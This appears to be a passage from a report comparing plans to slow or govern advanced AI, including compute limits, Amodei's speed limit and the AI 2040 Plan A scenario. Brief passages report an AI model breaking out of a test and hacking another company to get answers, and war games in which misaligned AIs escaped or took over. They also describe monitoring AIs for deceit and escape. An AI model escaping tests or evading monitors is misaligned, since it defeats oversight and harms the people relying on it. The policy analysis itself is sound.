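| Barnett and Scher | AI development that resumes only when people can justify confidence in its safety | The means to halt AI; a worldwide halt; research on safety | American security officials and researchers |
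| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence only once people can build it safely | Transparency measures; monitoring of chips; limits on training and research; a long halt | The US and China |
| Amodei | The benefits of AI with "very small" risks | Outside evaluators inside companies; rules in democracies; coordination with China | AI companies, starting with Anthropic |

### How much computing to allow

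The draft treaty is the clearest example of working backward from a goal to a number. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Companies train the most advanced AI on thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count, so the treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Governments would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous.

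The treaty also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level. A group that wanted to cheat would have to wait that long or buy enough chips to attract attention.

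That calculation assumes that training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would be 243 times lower after five years, and 16 chips could do two years' work in three days. They therefore want governments to restrict research on better training methods too, although they recognise that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to check by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers.

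Aguirre proposes a starting limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, which governments could adjust. Companies would have to report any model above 10²⁵. Chipmakers would build the limit into the hardware, for example by making chips that connect only to approved chips or stop working when a licence runs out. Aguirre argues that inspectors would then need only the cooperation of a handful of large companies, rather than intrusive surveillance.

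If training methods become three times more efficient each year, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls a thousandfold in a little over six years. A run of 10²⁴ operations could then produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ today. Aguirre accepts that the limit on computing may have to fall, and that it probably won't prevent dangerous AGI unless it is quite low.

Aguirre therefore adds liability. Anyone who developed or operated AGI would be responsible for the harm it did, even if they had been careful, and some could face criminal charges. Developers could escape this strict standard by showing their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes companies would then not build AGI until they could make it safe, and he thinks governments could pass such a law faster than they could set up a regulator. But a lawsuit cannot compensate anyone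 after a catastrophe that nobody survives, and a company that expects its AI to be safe may accept the risk. Aguirre agrees that liability cannot prevent the largest dangers, so he wants a licensing system to follow.

### Who goes first

Most of these plans depend on cooperation between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

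These estimates are a serious problem for the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, in which countries pass laws that are supposed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The international institutions meant to keep the system stable come only in the second phase. Miotti and colleagues say the laws would work "with correct execution", which presumably means that every country able to build superintelligence adopts them at about the same time. A government that passed its laws early would have no assurance that the others would soon follow.

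Scher and colleagues put international verification into the treaty itself, but governments would still have to sign it. They acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. But leaders might not believe that figure, or they might believe it and race anyway because they trusted their own engineers more than the other country's.

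Scher and colleagues therefore propose building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with inexpensive steps that make each side's activities more visible. Arms control agreements have often developed this way. Aguirre thinks either an intense public education campaign or a serious disaster caused by AI would have to change people's minds, and hopes education will be enough. Under either approach, a planner can estimate how long it would take to count the chips but not how long it would take to persuade two presidents, so nobody can calculate the plan's slack.

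Delay also makes the later steps harder. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that if governments waited, more countries might set up secret data centres, and that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones.

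Critics may also object that a government could use the treaty's monitoring to oppress people. Scher and colleagues reply that narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce that danger, and that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a reasonable argument for choosing the treaty over an uncontrolled race, but not over a less intrusive agreement.

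Barnett and Scher describe three scenarios in which governments do not cooperate. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", companies carry on much as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to attack rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the threat of sabotage and high in the other two.

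These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt. They list "difficult to implement" as a separate drawback, so the low rating does not measure how dangerous it would be for a government to attempt a halt and fail. The scenarios are still useful for planning because Barnett and Scher ask how the world could move from each of them to a halt, which gives planners other routes to consider if one is closed. They also list about 400 research questions, including how an American project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

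### A speed limit

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are so great, and he believes companies can build it safely. But by September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had decided that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up.

That essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States coordinate with China while continuing to restrict chip exports. In November, Amodei outlined a law that would add risk assessments, testing, audits, and a limit on how quickly AI could help improve itself.

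The limit would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), the company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Earlier in November, the evaluator METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

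In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) worked out what a 14-day wait for each new generation of AI might achieve. If AI is six generations away from escaping human control, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström generously assumed that no progress would happen during them, but Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model. If each new model lets them work 50% faster than the last, then in 14 days with the old model they would do about nine days' worth of work at the new speed. Each wait would therefore set them back only about five days, and even a 90-day wait would set them back only 30.

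The wait would matter much more if each AI model could build its successor in a day. A 14-day wait would then limit AI to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. Amodei's proposal would therefore do little to slow AI development at the present pace, but it could prevent a sudden acceleration if companies obeyed it.

Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Amodei argues that a leading company can influence the rest of the industry. For instance, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field.

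Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, thinks this is a poor bargain. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate", so competitors who copied them would not be safe either. But Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law, including Amodei's view that it should set a minimum standard that individual states can exceed.

Karpf (2026) had objected to the September essay, arguing in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. Amodei compared outside evaluators to banking regulators, but Karpf pointed out that banks obey regulators because the government can punish them. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering, which went ahead in November. The proposed law partly answers the objection about punishment, but until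 Congress passes something like it, Anthropic can shorten its wait whenever it likes.

### Planning for a world like today's

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a different way to plan for AI, which he called "nearcasting". A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what people should do. In follow-up essays, Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expects to develop such AI soon, and considered how it might make its systems safe and when it should deploy them.

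Nearcasters have to work with roughly the companies, governments and technology that already exist, while backcasters can assume new institutions as long as they explain how people will create them. Nearcasters don't need to predict how politics will change over twenty years, and they can repeat the exercise each year with updated facts. But if advanced AI arrives much later than they assume, their advice may no longer fit. They may also overlook measures that take a long time to prepare, such as an international system for inspecting chips.

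Planners can use a nearcast to test which of a backcast's measures would be ready if AI were about to escape human control next year. The MIRI treaty would probably have no signatories. Governments might manage to pass Aguirre's liability law, since he thinks they could clarify responsibility for the most dangerous systems without first writing detailed standards. Amodei's plan looks best on this test because parts of it already exist, such as Anthropic's outside evaluators. But a company could follow those parts exactly and still lose control of its AI, so planners have to judge separately whether the measures that are ready would be enough.

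### Did the goal or the policy come first?

One way to tell whether planners derived their steps from an end state is to change the end state and see whether the steps change too. The MIRI treaty's fixed ban on large training runs would make no sense if the aim were supervised progress towards superintelligence by 2040, as in the AI Futures Project's plan. The treaty's limits on chips and research also fit together closely, because each closes a gap that the others would leave. Both features show that the treaty's steps were planned backward from its goal.

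It is easier for MIRI than for most planners, because a ban on building superintelligence is very close to the goal of not having it yet. Barnett and Scher had also favoured a halt six months before they and two colleagues published the treaty. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to check which alternatives they rejected and why.

The most important alternative to a long halt is to have AI do the safety research, which might allow a much shorter pause. Scher and colleagues accept that this "might work" if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble. They have therefore not shown that a long halt is the only route to safe superintelligence, and someone more optimistic about automated research could accept all their calculations and still reject the treaty.

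Scher and colleagues also leave open the exact conditions for ending the treaty's restrictions. Governments might lift them once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and agreed on which methods work. The treaty is worked out backward in detail from the halt, but in much less detail from the future that is supposed to follow it.

The order of phases in *A Narrow Path* follows from its goal, since a science of safe AI takes time, which humanity will have only if nobody builds superintelligence first. Aguirre's liability rules also follow from his goal, because they are strictest for the combination of abilities he wants to prevent. His computing limit follows less clearly from that goal. He had already proposed hard limits in a November 2023 version of the essay, and he admits that the limit probably needs other rules alongside it to prevent AGI. The feasibility of the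 book's four main measures depends on the US and Chinese governments at least as much as on the hardware, though the book's website describes all four as "politically feasible".

Amodei's steps would change very little if he had a different goal. Both a supporter of a halt and someone hoping for superintelligence in 2028 would want outside evaluators and risk assessments. The waiting period is more closely tied to a particular outcome, since it would prevent AI from improving itself without human control. But making the risks "very small" doesn't imply a wait of any particular length, whether 14 days or 90. Amodei has mostly attached a goal to policies that a company like Anthropic could accept, and he says that its basic strategy has not changed since its founding. Those policies may well be worth adopting, but they include no way to tell how far they would move anyone toward the goal.

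### Milestones so far

By December 2026, a few of the earliest steps had happened. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators. Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an Accord on Super Intelligence that recommends something similar to his evaluators for the whole industry. Scher and colleagues want to begin with confidence-building measures like a hotline, though it requires far less of a country than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

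National laws are further behind. *A Narrow Path* called for immediate legislation in 2024, but Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026) reports that AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled. Terry (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposals. Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party will control both houses of Congress from January, but the White House may resist.

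Anthropic also plans to start training its next model in January. The Straits Times reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. This is a stopping condition, but Anthropic itself will decide whether the condition is met.

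## AI 2040: Plan A as a detailed case

The AI roadmaps mostly list what governments should do and include less about how a president would come to do it or how rivals would respond. The AI Futures Project tried to work out both in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story released in July 2026 with more than a dozen supplements on technical and economic details. Thomas Larsen led the work. The Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* names five co-authors: Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes the result as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

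### From the 2028 election to 2040

In the story, AI keeps improving through 2027 and 2028 much as it does now. Companies give more work to AI agents but still need people to manage them. By the 2028 presidential election, AI is the issue that Americans talk about most. The group doesn't identify the winner, who carries out whichever policy he or she argued for in the campaign. Kokotajlo described the options to Lawfare, in order of how much they would slow AI down:

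| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Lets its companies race as fast as they can | No |
| C | Slows down a little for safety, but stays ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down a little and holds China back, by anything from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes | No |
| A | Slows down together with China, with each side inspecting the other | Yes |
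| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down | Yes |

American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones in August 2026, so Plan C could delay superintelligence by only a few months. The group also wrote short stories about the plans it does not recommend. As Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China also negotiate in the stories about Plans B, C and D, but the talks fail because Washington won't let China check what American companies are doing. He admits that the list of plans leaves out at least one option, in which the United States slows down alone and hopes that China follows.

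Under Plan A, the new president makes a deal with China in 2029, and both countries stop training new models for about six months while they set up inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten, new AI chips are fairly easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use a power station's worth of electricity, and inspectors can trace many of the others through customer records. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of all chips this way. Each country then moves its chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect.

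Some of these data centres only serve customers, whose conversations stay private. Engineers limit the connections between the chips there, which makes training a model extremely inefficient. Companies do their research and training at other sites, where they have to publish almost everything.

In the early 2030s, the United States and China allow more capable AI, raising their limits together and at the same rate. Most other major countries join them. In the mid-2030s they pause again, when AI matches the best human experts. AI at that level is enough to transform the economy, since companies can add AI workers as fast as factories can make chips and robots. Governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year, compared with the 3% or 4% of recent years. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and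 reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

Meanwhile, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres, where people and other AIs watch them for signs of deceit or attempts to escape. Around 2040, when people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few powers that could cause a catastrophe, such as the use of nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a president who was attempting a coup. The AIs start work on superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says this happens so quickly only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

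### Four principles

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

1. Buy time, by not letting AI improve itself at full speed.
2. Make research on advanced AI completely transparent.
3. Spread advanced AI among many companies and countries.
4. Make the progress reversible in case the deal breaks down.

Transparency would help scientists study alignment and would make it harder for anyone to misuse AI for political ends. For instance, a company whose chatbot has 100 million American users could train it to subtly favour one candidate. If the company had to publish its training methods, outsiders could detect the bias. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo, who doesn't trust ordinary auditors, insisted on full publication, though he suspects it is the part of the plan governments are least likely to adopt.

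The third principle mostly follows from the first two. If nobody races ahead and everyone can read the leaders' research, other companies will catch up. The plan leaves each country to regulate its own companies, and Kokotajlo is frustrated by readers who think the group wants a single global regulator.

The group added the fourth principle because the others create a problem. Companies keep building data centres while the deal lasts, so the world might have 100 times as much compute when the deal collapses as when it began. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the extra chips to dry tinder. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, so 100 times as much would make it nine or ten times as fast. If the final step from automated AI research to superintelligence would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it would take five or six weeks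 after the collapse.

The proposed solution is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each would contain kill switches that both governments could use. The United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. An owner who expected a seizure would destroy the chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would let the two countries end an AI race without firing missiles at each other's territory.

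Even if the switches worked, destroying the chips would not erase what people had learned by using them, much of which companies would have published. A country could resume the race with the hardware of 2029 and the training methods of 2035. Kokotajlo sees some advantage in this, because people would understand alignment better too. Under the plan, regulators would also try to slow the discovery of better training methods, so that most progress comes from adding chips. If they are bad at that, progress will be much less reversible than the fourth principle suggests.

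Larsen argues in a supplement called "Plan A Assumptions" that building more data centres is a good idea only if three conditions hold, according to *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the scenario by hardlyworking1. Advancing quickly has to bring large benefits, such as staying ahead of secret projects, inspectors have to be able to verify what happens in the data centres, and governments have to be able to destroy the data centres reliably. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about half.

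### Was it a backcast?

The group set its goals before making a plan. It listed five dangers of building superintelligence: losing control of AI, extreme concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment and misuse by terrorists. An acceptable future is one that avoids all five, much as The Natural Step defines a sustainable society by the kinds of damage that society avoids.

But the group wrote the story forward, repeatedly asking what would happen next, instead of starting in 2040 and reasoning backward. The year 2040 is not a firm target, since the plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved. Still, the group has reasons not to wait for many decades. Treaties tend to collapse, ordinary computers may eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous AI, and a country that hid 1.5% of the chips might build superintelligence in somewhat more than ten years.

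The clearest example of planning backward came during revision. In an earlier post about its method, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project explains that it wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So the group added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. This also changed which policies it wanted governments to adopt now.

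This is how a backcaster finds a milestone, but it doesn't show that the milestone is necessary. When an interviewer suggested that Plan A requires verification technology that doesn't yet exist at scale, Kokotajlo disagreed. He said the two countries could start today by switching off their AI chips and sending people to check by touch that they were cold. They could then spend 6 to 18 months on a crash programme to develop monitoring devices and build new data centres with them installed. But nobody could use the old chips in the meantime, so companies would lose an enormous amount of business.

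Having the devices ready would avoid most of that cost. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first ones would cost less than $10 billion, and that they would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments would be far more likely to accept that expense than to switch off an industry. The crash programme therefore matters more to the plan's political feasibility than to its technical feasibility.

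The programme's required start date depends on the same estimates. In the story, the deal starts in 2029, about a year before AI would otherwise have taken off. Larsen chose that date partly because 2030 was his central estimate for superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, with a 50% chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. To keep a year's margin, the deal would then have to start by the beginning of 2028.

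| Deal begins | Latest start for a 6-month programme | Latest start for an 18-month programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | July 2028 | July 2027 |
| January 2028 | July 2027 | July 2026 |

In December 2026, governments still have time in three of the four combinations and are about five months late in the fourth. The election date is harder to change. The next president will take office in January 2029, and Kokotajlo estimates an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by then.

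### What the group assumes and what it predicts

The group recommends Plan A but presents its effects as predictions, as TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* notes. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "Plan A Assumptions" sets out the same distinction, that everything except the main recommendations should be read as a forecast of what would happen if governments followed them. He regrets not making this clearer. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the mixing of prediction and aspiration among many likely objections.

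Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries act naturally and will thwart America when doing so serves their interests. So Plan A assumes that the president makes China the offer and predicts that China accepts it. Some details combine a recommendation with a prediction. For example, the group recommends sharing the citizen's dividend with people abroad, but predicts that America would give them less than it gives its own citizens. Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run.

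The prediction about China is reasonable but conditional. The group expects Chinese leaders to accept an enforced tie because they are losing the race and have fewer chips. But Kokotajlo thinks they currently probably don't worry much about losing control of AI and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to refuse as long as they hold both views. The scenario therefore needs leaders in both Beijing and Washington to change their minds, but it assumes only the change in Washington.

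Even willing leaders might be unable to make a deal. If smugglers have brought chips into China that even its government can't find, the government won't be able to prove that it has no secret project. Kokotajlo therefore wants America to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

The boundary is least satisfactory inside the United States. The group expects the leading AI companies to oppose Plan A strongly and to find arguments for continuing to accumulate power. But as hardlyworking1 notes, it doesn't pursue the problem, because it has assumed that America acts well. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if voters dislike AI companies and candidates compete to sound toughest, the simplest promise is to have the government take the companies over. A president who kept that promise would gain sole control of America's most advanced AI, which Plan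 A is meant to prevent.

The group can legitimately assume that the president chooses this policy, because it wants to know what would happen if a president did. It has less justification for assuming away the reactions of American companies and voters, who could undo the policy after the president adopts it.

### The odds

Published estimates of the chance that Plan A will be adopted differ. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance. 80,000 Hours reports 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. The wider definition may explain part of the difference, and at least one author has also changed his estimate. In July, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers. By early August, according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for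 Plan A from 15%, the top of Friedman's range, to 18%, and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. The group kept correcting the scenario and its supplements until at least 23 September, so any of these numbers may be out of date.

Plan A could fail even if governments adopted it. Friedman reports that the group's own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together with his 18% estimate for adoption, this implies about a 15% chance (0.18 × 0.85) that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe.

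The 48% and the 15% are hard to reconcile. Kokotajlo thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI in a race under current conditions. If all the failed deals led to such a race, and half of those races ended in disaster, the chance of catastrophe from this cause alone would be 24%. The figures could still be consistent, because an impaired deal might survive without a race, and a deal that collapsed in its ninth year would leave people much better prepared than they are now. The two numbers may also reflect different people's judgements. But anyone who accepts both must assume that most failures would be fairly harmless.

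Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because national regulators approve a dangerous AI that they believe is safe, especially in the first years, when they have little experience. He thinks the second most likely failure is a breakdown of the deal, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan.

The group has tested its ideas in about 100 war games, in which people play presidents, company bosses and AIs. Most began a few months before companies automated AI research, and many ended with misaligned AIs in a position to take over. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but a few went badly. In one, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

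These games are useful for finding weaknesses, but ten are too few to support a figure like 15%. They also provide little evidence about adoption, because the organisers started from the assumption that the most difficult political step had already been taken.

### Political will

Friedman objects mainly to that step. He thinks a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". He considers Plan A an aspirational design exercise, and thinks its authors are honest in giving low odds but that those odds expose the problem.

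Kokotajlo agrees that Plan A is unlikely but replies that governments can change direction faster than experts expect. The Trump administration opposed almost all AI regulation, then abruptly ordered restrictions on an Anthropic model because people might bypass its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, which would have seemed impossible shortly before. After the scenario came out, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to gain the ability to slow AI down. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agreed, which encouraged Kokotajlo.

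These examples show that sudden change is possible, but Plan A also depends on the change coming early. In the war games, the United States and China quite often agree to switch off their data centres, but usually too late, after a dangerous AI has escaped. That is weak evidence about real governments, but it supports Friedman more than it supports Kokotajlo.

Friedman's objection is weaker against Plan A as a conditional claim about what would happen if the plan were adopted. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone has agreed to pay for the bridge. But the group also calls Plan A plausible enough to aim for, and a reader who puts the chance at 3% might reasonably aim for something else.

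### Starting at home

A criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo changed Kokotajlo's mind. As Kokotajlo recounts it, Ngo's essay "Selective optimism" argues that the group reinforces a harmful story about a race with China when it could challenge that story. Nobody can win such a race if whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. Ngo also thinks domestic concerns may influence each country's AI policy more than rivalry does.

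The group had adopted the language of a race because it believed officials in Washington think that way. Kokotajlo now calls the scenario "too DC-brained". He thinks it concedes that America can't regulate its companies until China does the same, although much of the American public wants regulation regardless of China.

He now thinks the United States should regulate first and then ask China to match it. China would be more likely to take an American proposal seriously if American companies had already accepted costly limits. Starting at home would also give some protection if AI advanced faster than expected during the negotiations. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

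The obvious danger is that China would catch up. The MIRI researchers who drafted a treaty estimated that this would take about six months if the United States paused alone. Kokotajlo thinks the danger is manageable because domestic rules would slow American companies rather than stop them, and Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances. He would also open talks with China at once and try to agree on matching rules within about four weeks. That is very fast for a negotiation between rivals. If the talks took a year, the United States would have to decide how much of its lead it was willing to lose.

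Under this revision, the government would regulate at home first, so it wouldn't have to wait for a summit, and its rules would do some good even if China refused. The plan would also depend less on the 2028 election, since Congress or the current president could begin.

### Half a deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, agrees that people outside AI companies should understand how AI systems are trained. But it objects that the plan contains only half of a deal, because it specifies in detail how governments would see what others are doing but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow.

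Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was deliberate. Countries would agree on transparency, then argue, bargain and threaten over each case. He compares this to how American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly during the Second World War without trusting each other. He hopes experts would develop a more formal process over time.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how such arguments might go. An Indian company publishes a technique that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Some academics suspect that the technique also makes the AI smarter. The American AI safety agency has only 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that a data centre in the ocean would harm fish. By the time the agency begins talks with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. Months later, researchers find signs that it may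 make AIs more deceptive, and the president must decide whether to threaten war over a disputed measurement. The commenter doubts that regulators working like this could slow progress by more than half.

The story portrays regulators unfavorably, but it describes the failure that Kokotajlo considers most likely. The group had hoped that compulsory publication would itself discourage research, since a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. Another commenter pointed out that the first company to use an idea still has an advantage. A third cited a podcast on which Dean accepted that most of the slowdown in new training methods has to "come from the regulatory side".

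That is a large concession, because the plan now relies on regulators to keep dangerous methods from spreading and to keep progress reversible, but it doesn't explain how regulators in different countries would settle a disagreement. Governments could agree that nobody may use a new method until every major regulator has approved it, which would keep the method out of use while regulators disagreed. Countries might reject that rule because it would give each of them a veto over the others' companies.

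Another possible objection is that nobody can design a deal like this in advance. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, noted that countries built up past arms control agreements over about 40 years, mostly in response to crises. Kokotajlo expects governments to muddle through this time too, but thinks they will do it better if they have already considered the possibilities. He gives the example of a Japanese war game held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and wrecked the attacking force, but the planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans would not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the real battle. The example supports planning, but it also shows that planners may go ahead even after finding a fatal flaw in their plan.

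### Slowing down or shutting down

People who want Plan S share the group's fear of superintelligence and think Plan A takes too many risks. The group considers Plan S a serious alternative but objects mainly that a shutdown would probably not last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A shutdown that collapsed after ten years might lead straight back to a race, with less progress on alignment made in the meantime. The world would also have to wait longer for new medicines and greater wealth.

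One commenter proposed making the shutdown hard to reverse. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and disperse the engineers. If the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another. Kokotajlo replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A, not sure".

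He was unsure about secret projects, which would have no public competitors in a shutdown. The commenter answered that chips mostly wear out after about five years, and that countries serious enough to blow up their own factories would probably discover a secret project and bomb it. Kokotajlo said the group's model of such projects doesn't clearly support either side.

Another commenter wanted to use a long shutdown to make people more intelligent, for example through genetic engineering, so that they could better solve alignment. Kokotajlo thought that raising the intelligence of a whole population would take at least 40 years. He also thought that more intelligent people might still race towards superintelligence, since many of those now racing are very intelligent.

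A third disagreement is about publishing research. One critic of Plan A would criminalize spreading new discoveries about AI, fearing that someone will find a method that works on modest hardware. Kokotajlo sees some benefit in this, but worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's secret research, both governments would learn of any such method, and either could use it without the other knowing.

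Kokotajlo has said he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep an agreement for decades. He has also said he would want something faster if he decided that even a ten-year slowdown would require America simply to trust the Chinese government.

The two plans may be more alike than they first appear. The version of Plan S that the group likes best also ends, after the world has had several years to work out a safe way to resume. The plans then differ on whether researchers need more capable AI during those years. The group points to its war games, in which players twice restricted compute so tightly that they made little progress on alignment. A new American administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. A supporter of Plan S could reply that the players' mistake was to lift the restrictions.

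## Theory of change in philanthropy and AI safety grantmaking

A charitable foundation that likes Plan A has to decide which of the plan's many steps to fund. It may have a few million dollars to give away this year, and it can't sign a treaty or inspect a data centre itself. Charities and aid agencies often explain such choices with a theory of change, an explicit causal chain from an organisation's activities to the long-term result it seeks. Funders of AI safety work now do the same.

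### From backward mapping to theory of change

The method comes partly from research on why government programmes so often change little in practice. In *Backward mapping*, Elmore (1979) contrasted two ways of planning a policy. Officials who map forward start with the aim of a law and work down through the agencies, specifying what each must do. This makes it easy to assume that the people at the top control everyone below them. Officials who map backward start at the bottom, with the behaviour they want to change, such as how a teacher spends a lesson. They then ask what each level above could do to affect that behaviour, and what resources it would need.

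The sociologist Carol Weiss brought similar reasoning to evaluation in 1995. Her *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* uses the example of a programme that trains disadvantaged young people for jobs. Its organisers assume that these people are out of work because they lack skills and good working habits. Weiss listed 15 steps in the organisers' reasoning, including that young people will hear about the course, sign up, attend regularly and learn what it teaches, and that employers will then hire them and they will stay in the job.

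Even the best programmes of this kind raised employment by only 5% to 10%. An evaluator who only counts jobs at the end can't tell whether the trainees stopped attending or learned a trade and found nobody hiring. The organisers need a better course if trainees stopped attending, but a better course won't help if nobody is hiring. In that case, their explanation of unemployment may be wrong. Weiss therefore wanted evaluators to check each step.

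Weiss was writing for the Aspen Institute, an American research organisation that later taught the method to community groups. Anderson's guide for the institute, *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, describes how to build the chain backward. The group first agrees on a long-term result and then asks which four to six conditions must exist just before it. It then asks the same about each condition, continuing for three to five levels. At this stage, members may write down only conditions, not actions, and should imagine they have unlimited power and money. Otherwise they tend to start with the programme they already run and look for reasons to continue it.

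Anderson uses preparing children for school as an example. The clinic and the figures in this table are invented.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term result | The change the group ultimately wants | Children start school ready to learn |
| Precondition | Something that must be true first | All children are healthy at age five |
| Indicator | Evidence that the precondition has been met | The share of five-year-olds with a healthy weight for their height rises from 70% to 90% in four years |
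| Activity | What someone does to bring it about | A clinic visits nursery schools |
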